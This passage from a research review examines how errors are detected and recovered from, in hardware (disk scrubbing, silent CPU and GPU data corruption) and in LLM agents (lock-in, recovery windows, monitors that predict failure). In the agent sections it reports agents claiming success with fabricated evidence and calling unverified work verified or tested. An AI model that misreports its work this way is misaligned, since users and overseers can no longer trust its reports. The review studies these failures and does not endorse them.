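Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tested the effect of delay directly. Their agent, based on Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. A quarter of the way through a run, the harness showed the agent an observation from two actions earlier. After zero, one, two or four more actions, the researchers continued the run from the same state with and without a refresh, in which the harness performed an extra "look" action to show the agent its current surroundings. The model's output was deterministic, so any difference in the result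 came from the refresh.

Of 93 tasks that the agent had completed normally, it failed 30 after seeing one planted, outdated observation. In a separate set of 75 tasks, plausible but wrong information was again worse than an obvious fault. The agent succeeded in 81% of these tasks with correct observations, 72% when told that the observation was unavailable, and 60% with the outdated observation.

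A refresh one action later let the agent complete 15 of the 30 tasks it had failed, but made it fail four of the other 63. When the observation had been correct, the same refresh made it fail six of the 93. The researchers subtracted the refresh's effect on the success rate after a correct observation from its effect after an outdated one. The difference was 14 percentage points with no delay, and 18, 15 and 14 points after delays of one, two and four actions. Waiting up to four actions therefore did not visibly reduce the benefit of a refresh.

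This is weak evidence that delay is harmless, because the delays were short and the estimates were uncertain by about ten points either way. If each action had a 5% chance of making the error irreparable, waiting four actions would lose about 19% of the possible rescues, or about three out of 15. An experiment with 93 tasks could easily miss a loss of that size.

It is also unclear whether the refresh worked by correcting the error. In another set of tasks, a full refresh after a delay of four actions rescued ten. Performing the "look" action but hiding its result from the agent still rescued eight of those ten. Most of these rescues therefore did not require the correct information, so a late refresh is not quite the same as a late correction.

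Because unnecessary refreshes can do harm, Xiao and colleagues trained a rule to decide when to use them. On 75 new tasks, each with four kinds of observation, the rule raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming two. Refreshing whenever an error detector raised an alarm gave gains of about two points, and the difference between the two policies could be due to chance.

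### Hints after longer delays

The desktop experiment by Hu and colleagues covers delays of up to 25 steps. The agents made the errors themselves, but the researchers controlled what help the agents received. They started each attempt three times from the same saved state, once with no hint, once with a notice that an earlier step contained an error, and once with the error's location and type. The table combines their published counts for GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3.

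| Hint | Recovery, starting immediately after the error | Recovery, starting 5–25 steps later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 15% |
| An error exists | 30% | 21% |
| Location and type of the error | 42% | 34% |

Starting later lowered the recovery rate by about eight points whichever hint the agents received. But agents that learned the error's location late did better than agents that started immediately without a hint. Over this range of delays, a detector that locates errors could therefore be more useful than one that detects them sooner but can't locate them.

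The errors differ between the groups compared, as they did in the earlier results by error age. The difference in the last row is also small enough to be due to chance. A stronger test would reveal the same errors after both short and long delays, with enough tasks to detect a loss of a few percentage points.

Locating an error was often not enough to repair it. When an error had spread to another application, agents returned to its source in 33% of attempts without the location hint and 93% with it. With or without the hint, they completed the task in only about one in ten of the attempts that reached the source. These figures cover all six agents, including three that seldom completed such tasks even from a clean start.

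In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can restore an earlier state. They took desktop tasks that an agent had completed and kept those that succeeded every time the same actions were replayed. They then steered the agent into a wrong state one or five steps from a chosen target. They counted the target as restored if the screen matched and the task still succeeded when they replayed the rest of the original actions.

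Agents that simply continued the task seldom restored the earlier state. EvoCUA-32B, an open model trained for computer use, did so in less than 1% of cases. Giving agents the target state and telling them to return to it raised the restoration rate by an average of about 18 percentage points, so they could undo some errors that they did not undo unprompted. The test counts an agent as unsuccessful if it completes the task by another route, so it underestimates how often agents can overcome an error.

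With such a recovery procedure added to ordinary runs, the success rate rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B. Both changes were about as large as the variation between runs.

### Planted errors and agents' own errors

As with injected hardware faults, these results help predict reliability only if the planted errors resemble real ones. Planted errors can be easier to notice because they do not fit their surroundings. Some of Kraishan's altered values were impossible, such as a fuel level above the tank's capacity. Sinha and colleagues worried that the wrong answers they planted might contradict the model's written reasoning, so they also used a program to generate matching reasoning, and self-conditioning still occurred.

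Recovery also depends on the type of error. A misclick is simple to plant and usually leaves a visible trace, but such execution slips made up only 19% of the decisive errors in the failures that Hu and colleagues collected. When agents started immediately after the error without a hint, they recovered from 28% of the slips but only 3% of the other errors, which included misread pages and bad plans. The overall rate was 8%, so an experiment that planted only slips could overestimate recovery more than threefold.

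Planted errors can also be harder to notice than an agent's own mistakes. When an agent misreads a page, the correct information may still be in its context. But if a tool returns a wrong but believable price and the agent has nothing to compare it with, even a perfect reasoner could miss it. If a quarter of Kraishan's wrong values were undetectable in this sense, the estimated detection rate of 44% would correspond to 58% of the detectable ones. The flight-computer self-test had a similar problem with faults that could never affect a program.

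Researchers also often plant an error without the fault that would normally cause it. If they put a wrong total in a model's history, the model can still add correctly, so it has a good chance of finding the mistake if it checks. But if the model made the mistake itself because it misunderstood the task, it may misunderstand the task again when it checks. An agent is therefore probably less likely to notice its own error than a planted one with the same content.

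Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by replaying agents' own errors, a method that still lets researchers control the delay and the hints. But they sampled only errors that the agents had already failed to repair, so their recovery rates are probably too low for agent errors in general.

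## Field records of hidden errors in disks, memory and processors

Companies that run data centres learn of an error only when something detects it, whereas experimenters who inject errors already know about them. But the companies' errors occur in normal operation, and some of their records cover more than a million disks or processors.

### Latent sector errors

A disk stores data in small blocks called sectors. If a sector becomes unreadable, the error stays hidden until a program or a scrub tries to read it. Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues (2007), in *An Analysis of Latent Sector Errors in Disk Drives*, examined records from 1.53 million disks over 32 months. They found such latent sector errors on 3.45% of the disks, and the share varied by disk type.

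The storage systems scrubbed their disks on a schedule, typically every two weeks. The scrubber found more than 60% of the errors, and applications encountered the rest. This percentage does not measure the scrubber's detection coverage, because many of the other errors were probably in sectors that an application happened to read first, and the next scrub would have found them. The data also omit errors that neither the scrubber nor an application found.

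A disk can also return wrong data without reporting an error. Over 41 months, storage systems used their own checksums and other checks to find more than 400,000 such cases among 1.53 million disks. Without those checks, the systems would not have recorded any of these errors.

### Data loss during a rebuild

Disk arrays use redundant data to survive the loss of a disk. In RAID 5, a common design, each group of sectors contains one from every disk, and the array can recompute any one missing sector from the others in its group. When a disk fails, the array reads all the remaining disks to rebuild the lost contents on a new one. Schroeder, Damouras and Gill point out that a single latent error on one of those disks can then cause data loss, because the affected group is missing two sectors and the array can't recover them.

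Elerath and Pecht (2007), in *Enhanced Reliability Modeling of RAID Storage Systems*, model whole-disk failures and data corruption separately and do not assume that failures arrive at a constant rate. Their model can also set a minimum rebuild time based on the disk's capacity and transfer rate. For example, copying four terabytes at 100 megabytes per second takes at least 11 hours.

A simpler calculation with constant rates shows why scrubbing matters. Suppose an array has eight disks, and each has a 2% chance per year of failing completely. Each also develops latent errors at a rate of 1.3% per year, which is roughly what the field study implies if every disk was in use for all 32 months. The array has 0.16 disk failures per year on average. If a perfect scrub runs every T years, a latent error waits T/2 on average, so the chance that one of the other seven disks has one when a disk fails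 is about

7 × 0.013 × T/2

A second disk could also fail during the rebuild. If the rebuild takes 12 hours, the chance of this is 7 × 0.02 × 12/8,760, or about 1 in 5,000. The table gives the expected number of data losses per year among 10,000 such arrays.

| Time between scrubs | Losses from latent errors | Losses from a second disk failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 72.8 | 0.3 | 73.1 |
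| 3 months | 18.2 | 0.3 | 18.5 |
| 2 weeks | 2.8 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| 1 day | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Scrubbing every two weeks instead of every three months reduces data losses by a factor of six. With scrubs three months apart, rebuilding twice as fast would reduce losses by less than 1%. *Evaluating the Impact of Irrecoverable Read Errors on Disk Array Reliability* (2009) reached a similar conclusion using the records of Bairavasundaram and colleagues. It found that unreadable sectors could shorten the mean time to data loss by up to 99%, which cancelled most of the benefit of fast repairs.

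A latent error may destroy only a few sectors, though, while a second disk failure in a RAID 5 array destroys far more. An operator who can restore a few damaged files from a backup may therefore reasonably scrub less often than the table suggests.

In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues count fast detection of latent faults among the most important protections for archives that must last for decades.

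### Clustered errors

Bairavasundaram and colleagues found that errors tend to occur close together on the disk and in time, contrary to the assumption in the calculation above that they occur independently and at a constant rate. For most disk models, more than 80% of the affected disks had fewer than 50 errors.

Clustering makes an average error rate misleading. Reported read-error rates for disks of the mid-2000s range from 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 3.2 × 10⁻¹³ per byte. At the highest rate, reading an entire four-terabyte disk would produce 1.3 errors on average. If errors were independent, 72% of such reads would hit at least one, compared with fewer than 3% if errors always came in groups of 50 on the same disk. In the clustered case, an engineer who assumed independence would overestimate the risk of a failed rebuild almost 30-fold.

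For a disk that has just had its first error, the average error rate is too low, because more errors are likely to follow soon. By the square-root rule for inspections, a disk whose hazard has risen a hundredfold needs scrubbing ten times as often. In *A Clean-Slate Look at Disk Scrubbing*, Oprea and Juels used the recorded error patterns to design new scrubbing strategies, which they judged by Mean Latent Error Time, a measure of how long a disk is exposed to undetected errors. Schroeder and colleagues also used field data to evaluate five scrubbing policies.

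### Faulty processors

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) lists four possible outcomes of a hardware fault, using definitions from the Open Compute Project, an industry group. The fault may have no effect on the output, the hardware may correct the error, or the hardware may detect an error it cannot correct. The fourth outcome is silent data corruption, in which the output is wrong and nothing reports it. A memory log can count errors that the hardware corrects or detects, but not silent ones.

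Processors are harder to check than memory because a newly calculated value has no stored copy to compare it with. *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild* (Dixit, Boyle and colleagues, 2022) describes a processor at Meta that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156.24, which caused rows to go missing from a database.

Such processors are rare, but large companies have many of them. Dixit and colleagues put the rate at about one device in a thousand. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested over a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months and found that 3.61 in 10,000 corrupted data (*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, 2023). The rate ranged from 0.08 to 9.3 in 10,000 across processor designs.

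Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report that about 5,000 chips per million at Google have manufacturing defects that the makers' tests missed, while the industry expects at most 500. About 1,000 chips per million cause silent corruption. The next table shows how Google found defective machines of one widely used type. Each row counts only machines that the methods in the rows above had missed.

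| Method | Share of defective machines found | Machines per million |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before the machine entered service | 12% | 479 |
| Tests during its service life | 29% | 1,099 |
| Analysis of crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into important software | 10% | 393 |

The crash analysis works because a defect usually affects one part of a chip. Google suspects a processor core if at least 80% of a machine's operating-system crashes occur on it. There must also be at least five crashes within 30 days, in at least three different functions, because repeated crashes in a single function suggest a software bug. In over 70% of cases, further tests showed that the suspected core silently corrupted data. Crashes can therefore help engineers find silent errors, but this method cannot find a defect that never causes a crash.

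Alibaba found 90% of its faulty processors before they entered service, compared with Google's 12%. Alibaba's early tests weren't necessarily better, because Alibaba tested processors at three points before service and its total includes only faults that its tests could find. More than half of Google's defective machines were found in other ways. If Google had counted only the machines its tests found, the share found before service would have been 30%.

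Google and Alibaba also report very different error frequencies. At Google, the median faulty processor gave one wrong output per 1,200 hours of testing. At Alibaba, repeating a test that a faulty processor had failed produced more than one error a minute in about half of cases. Much of the difference probably arises because Google ran many tests, while Alibaba measured only those that the processor was known to fail.

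A test can also miss a defect because it runs under the wrong conditions. One of Alibaba's processors failed one test only above 59°C, and days of testing at lower temperatures found nothing. Of 633 tests, 560 found no errors in a group of tens of thousands of processors. The chance of detecting a defective processor therefore depends on the defect, the test and the temperature, so a single constant detection rate is no more realistic here than it was for the flight computer.

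### Thorough tests and fast tests

Meta uses two testing tools that make different trade-offs between detection coverage and latency. Fleetscanner tests a machine while it is out of service for maintenance, so its tests can run for minutes. Ripple runs tests lasting less than a second alongside the machine's normal work. Dixit and colleagues compared the two on one family of processor defects, using about three years of data.

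Fleetscanner found 93% of the detected faults but needed five to six months to cover all the machines. Ripple found 77%, and it took only about 15 days to find the 70% that both tools could detect. Only Ripple found the other 7%, some of which appear when a processor switches rapidly between tests and other work.

Which tool is better depends on how long a faulty machine would otherwise stay in service. Suppose that 100 machines develop faults at random times, and that at least one tool can find each fault. Fleetscanner tests every machine once every six months and Ripple once every 15 days, and each tool always finds the faults it can find. The mean delay before detection is then about 91 days for Fleetscanner and 7.5 days for Ripple. The table gives the total days that the 100 machines spend in service with an undetected fault.

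| Tool | If machines stay in service for 1 more year | If machines stay in service for 3 more years |
|---|---|---|
| Fleetscanner only | 11,000 | 16,100 |
| Ripple only | 9,000 | 25,800 |
| Both | 2,700 | 2,700 |

Ripple is better over one year because it finds most faults quickly. Fleetscanner is better over three years because the 23 faults Ripple can't find outweigh Fleetscanner's delays. The break-even point is about 16 months. Using both is far better than using either alone, since Ripple shortens the wait for most faults and Fleetscanner finds nearly all the others.

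In an engineering report on its AI hardware, Meta (2025) says Fleetscanner now covers all machines every 45 to 60 days, which would reduce the total for both tools to about 1,200 days. Meta has also added Hardware Sentinel, which looks for faulty cores in records of software exceptions and needs no test time. Meta says Hardware Sentinel outperforms the testing methods by 41%.

### Faults missing from the records

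The coverage figures for Fleetscanner and Ripple are shares of the faults that at least one of them found. If another 50 faults had escaped both tools, Fleetscanner's true coverage would be 62%, not 93%. A detector that finds *a* out of *K* known faults has a coverage of at most *a*/*K*, because there may be more than *K* faults. For the same reason, the share of machines known to be faulty is a lower limit on the true share.

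The number of faults that two detectors both found can be used to roughly estimate how many both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, from the number of animals they catch twice. Fleetscanner found 70 of the 77 faults that Ripple found, or 91%. If the two tools missed faults independently, Fleetscanner would have found about 91% of all faults. The total would then be about 102, with two missing from the records.

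However, Meta adapted Ripple's tests from Fleetscanner's, so a fault missed by one tool is more likely to be missed by the other too. The number of undetected faults is therefore probably higher than two, but the data can't show how much higher.

Experience at Google suggests that tests can miss many faults. Mitra and colleagues describe many occasions when new discoveries slowed and the tests seemed comprehensive, until further tests found many more defective chips. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also found some faults that Alibaba's standard tests could not detect.

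A processor that passes a test can still develop a fault later. Meta repeated the same calculation on one device every day, and the first wrong result came after six months. A newly detected fault can therefore be a recent change in the hardware or an old defect that earlier tests missed. An analyst who counts old defects as new will overestimate the rate at which faults arise and underestimate their latency.

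### AI training clusters

Training a large AI model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The chips exchange results at every step, so one faulty chip can corrupt the whole model. According to developer reports cited in *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta blamed silent corruption for six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

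The six interruptions may reflect only a small part of the corruption in the Llama 3 cluster. Mitra and colleagues added checks to thousands of training jobs on Google AI chips already known to be defective, and the median rate was one wrong output per 1,100 hours of checking. If one in a thousand of the Llama 3 cluster's roughly 16,000 chips were defective and gave wrong outputs at that rate, the cluster would have produced about 19 wrong outputs in 54 days. This comparison is rough, because Google's chips differ from those in the cluster and Meta may have removed some faulty chips beforehand.

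The effect of an error determines how soon anyone notices it. Some errors produce a value that is not a valid number, which spreads through the calculations and can halt the cluster. Others slightly alter the gradients, the values that determine how training changes the model. According to Meta, training then appears to progress, and the effects can take weeks or months to show.

When engineers find a hidden error, they have to repeat the training done since it occurred. If a harmful error occurred every ten days and took one day to detect, this would add about 10% to the training time. If detection took 30 days, three more errors would occur on average before anyone found the first. The added time is probably less in practice, since training can recover from some errors without help.

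The size of an error's immediate effect is a poor guide to how harmful it is. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into small language models and found that some faults in the attention calculation hardly changed the training loss at first but did the most lasting damage. An alarm that responds only to sudden jumps in the loss could miss these faults.

Continuous checking would find more errors but would use a lot of computing power. Mitra and colleagues suggest checking only part of the time, since a defective chip tends to make errors repeatedly. If 1% of its work were checked, a chip that makes an error every minute would be found after about 100 minutes. At that rate, the median chip in Google's measurements would run for about 12 years and produce about 100 wrong outputs before the first detection. Occasional checks therefore suit chips that make errors often,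 while rarer errors need targeted tests or more frequent checks.

Most of the detailed field evidence still concerns ordinary processors. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) notes that Google, Meta, ByteDance and DeepSeek have all drawn attention to silent data corruption in AI training. It adds that training on hardware known to be faulty is rarely feasible. Researchers therefore rely largely on simulated faults. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* describes the error patterns of data-centre GPUs as underexplored.

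## Failed agent runs traced back to their decisive error

Agent runs leave a fuller record than disks or processors do, because a trajectory includes every action. Someone who knows a run failed can therefore search the trajectory for the error that caused the failure.

### Three points in a failed run

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied agents that do programming tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They combined seven models with three harnesses and gave each combination the same 89 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark. After they excluded incomplete runs, 1,794 remained, with over 63,000 steps in total. The agents succeeded in 610 runs and failed in 1,184. Annotators marked three points in each failed run.

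| Point | Definition | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that determined the failure, which may not be the first error in the run | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the agent made no successful repair | 12 |
| First observable sign | The first outward evidence of the error, such as an error message, if there was any | 16 |

The median failed run had 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came in the first third.

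The median error and median lock-in are five steps apart, but the median recovery window, measured within each run, is only one step. Both figures are correct because the median of the differences need not equal the difference between the medians. In an invented example, three runs have errors at steps 3, 7 and 20 and lock-in at steps 12, 7 and 21, respectively. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in is at step 12, but the recovery windows are nine, zero and one steps, with a median of one.

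The same caution applies to the delay before the first sign. Zhao and colleagues put it at about ten steps by comparing two medians, 7 and 16, so the typical delay within a run could be longer or shorter.

The recovery windows vary widely, as their published figures imply:

| Steps between error and lock-in | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 39.1% |
| 1 or 2 | 17.0% |
| 3 to 10 | 23.7% |
| More than 10 | 20.2% |

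Even if detection and repair together took only one step, they would come in time for at most 60.9% of the errors. If they took three steps, the limit would be 43.9%. For the 39.1% with no window, only a check before the action could help.

The risk of lock-in also seems to fall with an error's age. Of the errors that did not lock in immediately, about 15% locked in at each of the next two steps, and about 9% of the remainder at each of the following eight. The three-state chain would give the same percentage at every step because r and b are constant. Differences between errors could explain the decline, since deleting the only copy of a file is immediately irreversible, while a wrong assumption may stay fixable for a long time.

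### A website in the wrong directory

In one failed run, an agent based on GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent assumed it had worked, but it was still in the starting directory. The search had probably found nothing, in which case the command reports no error and leaves the agent in the same directory.

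At step 6 the agent ran two Git commands to set up a branch. These also printed nothing, and the agent then began to build the site. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in here because the agent never questioned its location again. It wrote pages for the next 16 steps without seeing an error message. At step 23 it tried to add the finished site to the repository, and Git reported that the directory was not a repository.

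The recovery window was therefore four steps, and the first sign came 17 steps after lock-in. At step 3, checking whether the current directory belonged to a repository would have exposed the mistake before the agent had built anything on it. Lock-in here records what the agent did rather than what was still possible, so even at step 23 the agent could perhaps have copied the pages to the right place.

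### Responses to error signals

Observable signs of error were about as common in successful runs (74%) as in failed ones (72%). But agents responded to at least one sign before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recovery depends less on whether a sign appears than on whether the agent acts on it.

The comparison probably exaggerates this effect. A successful run never locks in, so a response at any step counts. In a failed run, a response counts only if it comes before lock-in, and many first signs came after lock-in. Runs in which the agent responds and repairs the error are also likely to end up in the successful group.

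Most agents kept working after lock-in. The next table shows what they mainly did.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Trying to repair the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Running checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
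| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

The second row covers runs in which the agent recognised that something was wrong but misdiagnosed the cause. These runs used more steps than any other group, so noticing a problem did not shorten them.

Fabrication was more common than the last row suggests, because it also occurred alongside the other behaviours. In all, agents claimed success with fake evidence in 26% of failed runs, and 84% of this fabrication began at or after lock-in. A detector that relies on the agent's own account would therefore be least reliable in these runs, where detection is most needed.

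### A monitor that reads the run so far

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether another model could recognise a failing run while it was in progress. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a trajectory, without the outcome, and asked whether the run had already locked in. The test used 2,659 excerpts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. The monitor detected 18.2% of locked-in cases (its recall) when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the task's main requirements.

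The requirements helped most with errors that look normal to someone who doesn't know the goal. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for ignored requirements and from 15% to 32% for false premises, such as the wrong directory, but only from 38% to 42% for problems in the environment, which usually show in the agent's behaviour. False premises were the most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%, and a monitor without the requirements would miss most of the errors they cause.

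When the monitor flagged a run as locked in, it was right 82% of the time. But half of the runs in the test had failed, and a smaller share of alarms is correct when failures are rarer. Suppose that one case in 20 has locked in, recall is 28.8%, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 2.5% of the other cases (about the rate for early excerpts from successful runs). Only 38% of its alarms would be correct.

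The median lead time before lock-in was zero. The monitor flagged between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures before lock-in, so even perfect repairs after those alarms would have rescued fewer than one in 11 failed runs. This is partly because the monitor was asked whether the run had already locked in, and the correct answer before lock-in is always no. Testing whether a monitor can make use of the recovery window would require asking whether the run contains an uncorrected error.

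Other evidence suggests that early warning is difficult. Published monitors often score between 0.85 and 0.94 on AUROC, the probability that a failed run receives a higher risk score than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found that such scores can come from recognising hard tasks. In its example, an agent attempted two tasks ten times each, and succeeded nine times on one and once on the other. A predictor that uses only these success rates and no information from the run scores 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but it cannot predict which attempts at either task will fail. In the study's comparisons between attempts at the same task, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55.

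Agents' own uncertainty is not a much better early signal. *Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five measures of it and found that none had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run. The best measure reached 0.85, but only once the run was complete.

Monitors trained on past runs can detect more failures. Huang, Hu and colleagues (*PrefixGuard*, 2026) trained one that caught between 56% and 93% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark, when they targeted a false-alarm rate of 10% of successful runs. However, they measured how long before the end of the run each alarm came, not whether it came before lock-in. In one of their examples, the first alarm came at step 13 of 20. If that run had locked in at step 12, stopping it at the alarm could have avoided seven steps of wasted work, but the task would still have failed.

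### Detection without repair

Wang and colleagues traced errors through 95 failed multi-agent runs, mostly on question-answering tasks, to find the earliest fault whose effects carried through to the failure. In the collection that supplied 88 of the runs, the median position of this fault was 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the fault and the final wrong output, or the end of the run, was 67% of the run's length.

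In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), evidence in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41 they had it in their input but never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, one agent supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

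They describe a similar case in which a team of agents tried to fix a slider in a plotting program. One agent ran a test that opened a window for a person to operate, so it produced no useful output. The agent reported that the problem was solved, but added that the output was "just an example". The planning agent thanked it for the results, declared the fix tested and ended the task.

An agent, tool or verifier explicitly flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). The agents responded in some way in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four responses removed part of the wrong state, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents returned to the same loop in a different form.

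Coverage is the product of detection coverage and the chance of repair, so detection doesn't increase it if no repair follows. With a 10% chance of repair, doubling detection coverage from 31% to 62% would raise coverage only from 3% to 6%. Raising the chance of repair to 50%, with detection coverage still at 31%, would give about 16%.

Wang and colleagues judged that rolling the agents' own state back to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated the error after the rollback.

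### Why failures alone do not give coverage

The study found no successful repairs partly because of its design. If a response had removed all of the wrong state, the fault would not have led to the failure, so the study would not have counted it. The run might also have succeeded, which would have excluded it from the sample. Agents that usually repair their errors could therefore produce the same result.

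Let d be the detection coverage and ρ (rho) the chance of repair after detection. Suppose that agents repair only errors they have detected, and that every unrepaired error causes a failure. A share 1 − dρ of all errors then causes failures, and a share d(1 − ρ) does so despite detection. Among failures, the share with a detected error is

d(1 − ρ) / (1 − dρ)

Each row of the next table gives a value of 31%, the share that Wang and colleagues found.

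| Detection coverage d | Chance of repair after detection ρ | Coverage dρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The same data are therefore compatible with agents that repair none of their errors and with agents that repair 86% of them. Zhao and colleagues also examined successful runs and found that agents had recovered from at least one error in 71% of those runs, but this figure doesn't measure the share of errors that agents repaired.

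Studying only failed runs also makes recovery windows look shorter, much as losing some errors shortens the repair times an experimenter observes. Agents are more likely to repair errors that stay repairable for longer, and runs that recover may then succeed and be left out of the study.

### Lock-in in hindsight

Annotators already know that a run failed when they decide at which step the failure locked in. An agent with a 30% chance of success from some state will still fail from there seven times out of ten, and someone who sees only one of those failures may conclude that the task was already lost. Annotators therefore tend to place lock-in too early. In the desktop experiments by Hu and colleagues, some agents completed a task when restarted as many as 20 steps after an error that had ruined the original run.

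Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured the chance of success directly by restarting a coding agent based on Qwen3.6-27B from many points in each of 47 failed runs, about 330 times per run. They defined the decisive step as the one where the estimated chance of success fell most. The point of no return was the first step from which the chance stayed below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested.

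The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step, compared with the one-step window that Zhao and colleagues found. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the agents, tasks and definitions differ. Restarted agents also had only the steps left in the original budget, and 31% of restarts ran out of steps. Some runs may therefore have reached the point of no return because too few steps remained, even though the error was still fixable.

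In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps with no single large drop. A three-point timeline fits these runs poorly because no one step decided the outcome.

Shen and colleagues also asked four language models to read each trajectory and name the first mistake. They tested 95 of the steps the models named and found no drop in the agent's chance of success at 64. A human annotator did not do much better, with no drop at five of the ten steps tested. A step that looks harmless can also ruin the agent's chances. In one run, the chance of success fell from about 28% to zero after a file search led the agent to the wrong part of the program.

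Restarting the agent once its chances had fallen clearly below those of a fresh start would raise the success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to an estimated 57%. Restarting wherever a model had named a mistake would lower the success rate by an estimated three to eight percentage points. One reason is that the two newest models also found mistakes in eight out of ten successful runs, so this policy would have interrupted agents that were going to succeed.

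Restarting failed runs from intermediate steps supports the finding that errors can lock in well before they become visible. In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) studied failed trip-planning runs. They had a model continue from successive steps of each run and placed lock-in at the last step from which it could still meet the requirement. Lock-in occurred in the middle of the run in 14 of 20 cases. A rule-based check found contradictions between the plan and earlier search results in 27 failed runs, and in all 27 the wrong value first appeared when the agent wrote the final plan.

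### Annotators and older models

Agreement between annotators is also a limited check. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels, and two people then reviewed each failed run independently. The reviewers' weighted kappa was at least 0.94 for the three points in time, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. But both reviewers worked from the model's draft, which may have led them to the same answer.

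Wang and colleagues used Claude for all their annotations and did not measure its agreement with people following the same instructions. The closest substitute is a comparison with existing human labels for 88 runs. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs, and earlier than the human label in 37 of them. Some disagreement is expected because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, and that step may come after the error first occurred.

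Two other studies suggest that such labels can be unreliable. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two people sorted agent failures into 12 types and agreed with a kappa of 0.66, while a language model reached a kappa of only 0.51 against the reference labels. *CatchBench* (2026) found that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, still missed the decisive step in about half of failed runs. The figures of 72% and 31% could therefore change noticeably if people repeated the annotation.

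Some runs failed because of the model provider's content filter rather than an agent's mistake. Wang and colleagues searched the raw records of 58 runs by one multi-agent system and found that the filter had stopped the coordinating agent in 26 of them. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had given. Human annotators had blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. This result comes from a text search, so it does not depend on Claude's judgement.

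Both studies also describe older agents. Zhao and colleagues used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which completed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, depending on the model and harness. Wang and colleagues studied trajectories from two collections published in 2025.

Newer agents may fail for different reasons. In the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, 58% of decisive errors came from ignoring or misusing available information, and 33% from a lack of knowledge or skill. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* examined newer models on hard tasks and found that the failures were mostly wrong facts, faulty algorithms and code that failed hidden tests, which it attributes to gaps in knowledge and understanding. If the causes have shifted, detection alone would help newer agents less, because an agent that doesn't know how to do a step correctly probably can't repair it after an alarm.

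## Agent errors followed forward until repair

To count both the errors that agents repair and those they don't, researchers have to find errors in successful and failed runs and follow each one until the agent repairs it or the run ends. *When to Intervene?* does this for 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. In 986 of the runs, agents based on three models worked in desktop and browser applications. In the other 273, an agent based on GPT-5 used websites.

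The researchers marked as many as three points for each error. Onset is the step where the error first occurs. Recognition is the first step where the agent acknowledges the error or does something specific to correct it. Recovery is the first step where the recorded state meets a criterion written for that error. In one run, an agent looking for a flight selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field at step 3, then typed the airport code there. It noticed the error at step 5 and reopened the airline's site at step 8, so recognition came two steps after onset and recovery came five steps after onset.

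Two language models labelled the runs independently. Three researchers then checked every label, though they could see what the models had written. The method also misses any error that nobody noticed. If the desktop runs contained another 300 silent errors and the agents repaired none of them, the share of errors repaired would drop from 54.8% to 44%.

Agents repaired 725 errors, 172 (24%) of them without any visible sign of recognizing them. For example, an agent that keeps switching between two product pages can end the loop by choosing the right product. Coverage can therefore exceed the share of errors that agents visibly detect.

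### Repair rates and times

| Agent | Runs | Errors | Share repaired | Unrepaired errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
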